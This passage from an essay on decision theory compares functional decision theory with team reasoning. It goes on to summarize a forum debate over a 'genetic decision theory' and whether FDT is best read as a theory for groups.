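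Changing the payoffs alone doesn't produce cooperation, however. Gold and Sugden consider a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. The average payoffs are 8, 6 and 5. If each player separately tries to raise the average, she should cooperate if she expects cooperation and defect if she expects defection. As in Hi-Lo, this reasoning doesn't tell the players which action to choose. To resolve this, they have to ask which combination of actions is best for them as a pair.

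FDT and team reasoning both have agents compare whole patterns of choices, but only FDT relies on a claim of dependence between the agents' choices. A team reasoner can do her part without supposing that her partner would have acted differently if she had. The philosopher Woodard calls such reasons pattern-based, meaning that an act may be worth doing because it belongs to a good pattern, whether or not it helps to cause that pattern. The members of a team also don't have to do the same thing. When two people make a hollandaise sauce, one stirs while the other pours. They need to agree on who "we" are, but nobody needs a level of description at which stirring and pouring are the same computation.

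### Functional decision theory as a theory for groups

An essay on an internet forum argues that FDT and CDT give different answers to the twin dilemma only because they define an agent differently. CDT defines the agent as a particular physical system, while FDT defines it as an algorithm, wherever it runs. For comparison, the author invents a "genetic decision theory" in which people with the same genes are one agent. Identical twins who followed this theory would cooperate and earn more than a pair of CDT agents. Nobody would take this as evidence that an agent is a set of genes, so the author concludes that FDT's success with twins is no evidence that an agent is an algorithm.

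One reader liked the invented theory better than its author did. He argued that FDT is best understood as a theory for groups, such as a couple, a family, a nation or humanity, while CDT and EDT are for the individuals within them. He saw the disagreement between these theories in cases like the twin dilemma as a conflict between levels, like that between a cancer cell and its organism. In his view, a prisoner cooperates if he is concerned for his group and defects otherwise. The reader also thought that this would give FDT a physical basis, since group members have brains that can cause things, while an abstract algorithm can't cause anything.

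This proposal is closer to team reasoning than to FDT. The twins in FDT's standard example may care nothing for each other, and each cooperates to get her own $1,000,000. Under FDT, the choices of five devoted family members would not count as one choice if all five reasoned differently.

Other readers raised a more practical objection to grouping people by their genes. Two people with the same genes may follow different decision theories, so the one who relies on genetic decision theory cooperates while the other defects. Someone who grew up with a twin and often saw him decide differently has good evidence that the two are not one agent. The essay's author agreed, and added that we should judge a conception of the agent by how well it predicts choices rather than by how much its followers earn. Another reader had suggested letting the theories compete in a simulated world to settle the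 matter, but the winner would depend on which problems came up. If many of them resembled the case of the man deciding whether to have children, FDT agents would do badly.

The reader who proposed the group theory thought that people find the boundary of their agency by experiment. A mafia boss sees others obey his orders and comes to believe that he controls the group, while an ordinary member learns that he does not. Experiment is a sensible way to discover causal control, but if two strangers in separate rooms tried it, each would find that she could not affect the other and would conclude that her agency did not extend beyond her own room.
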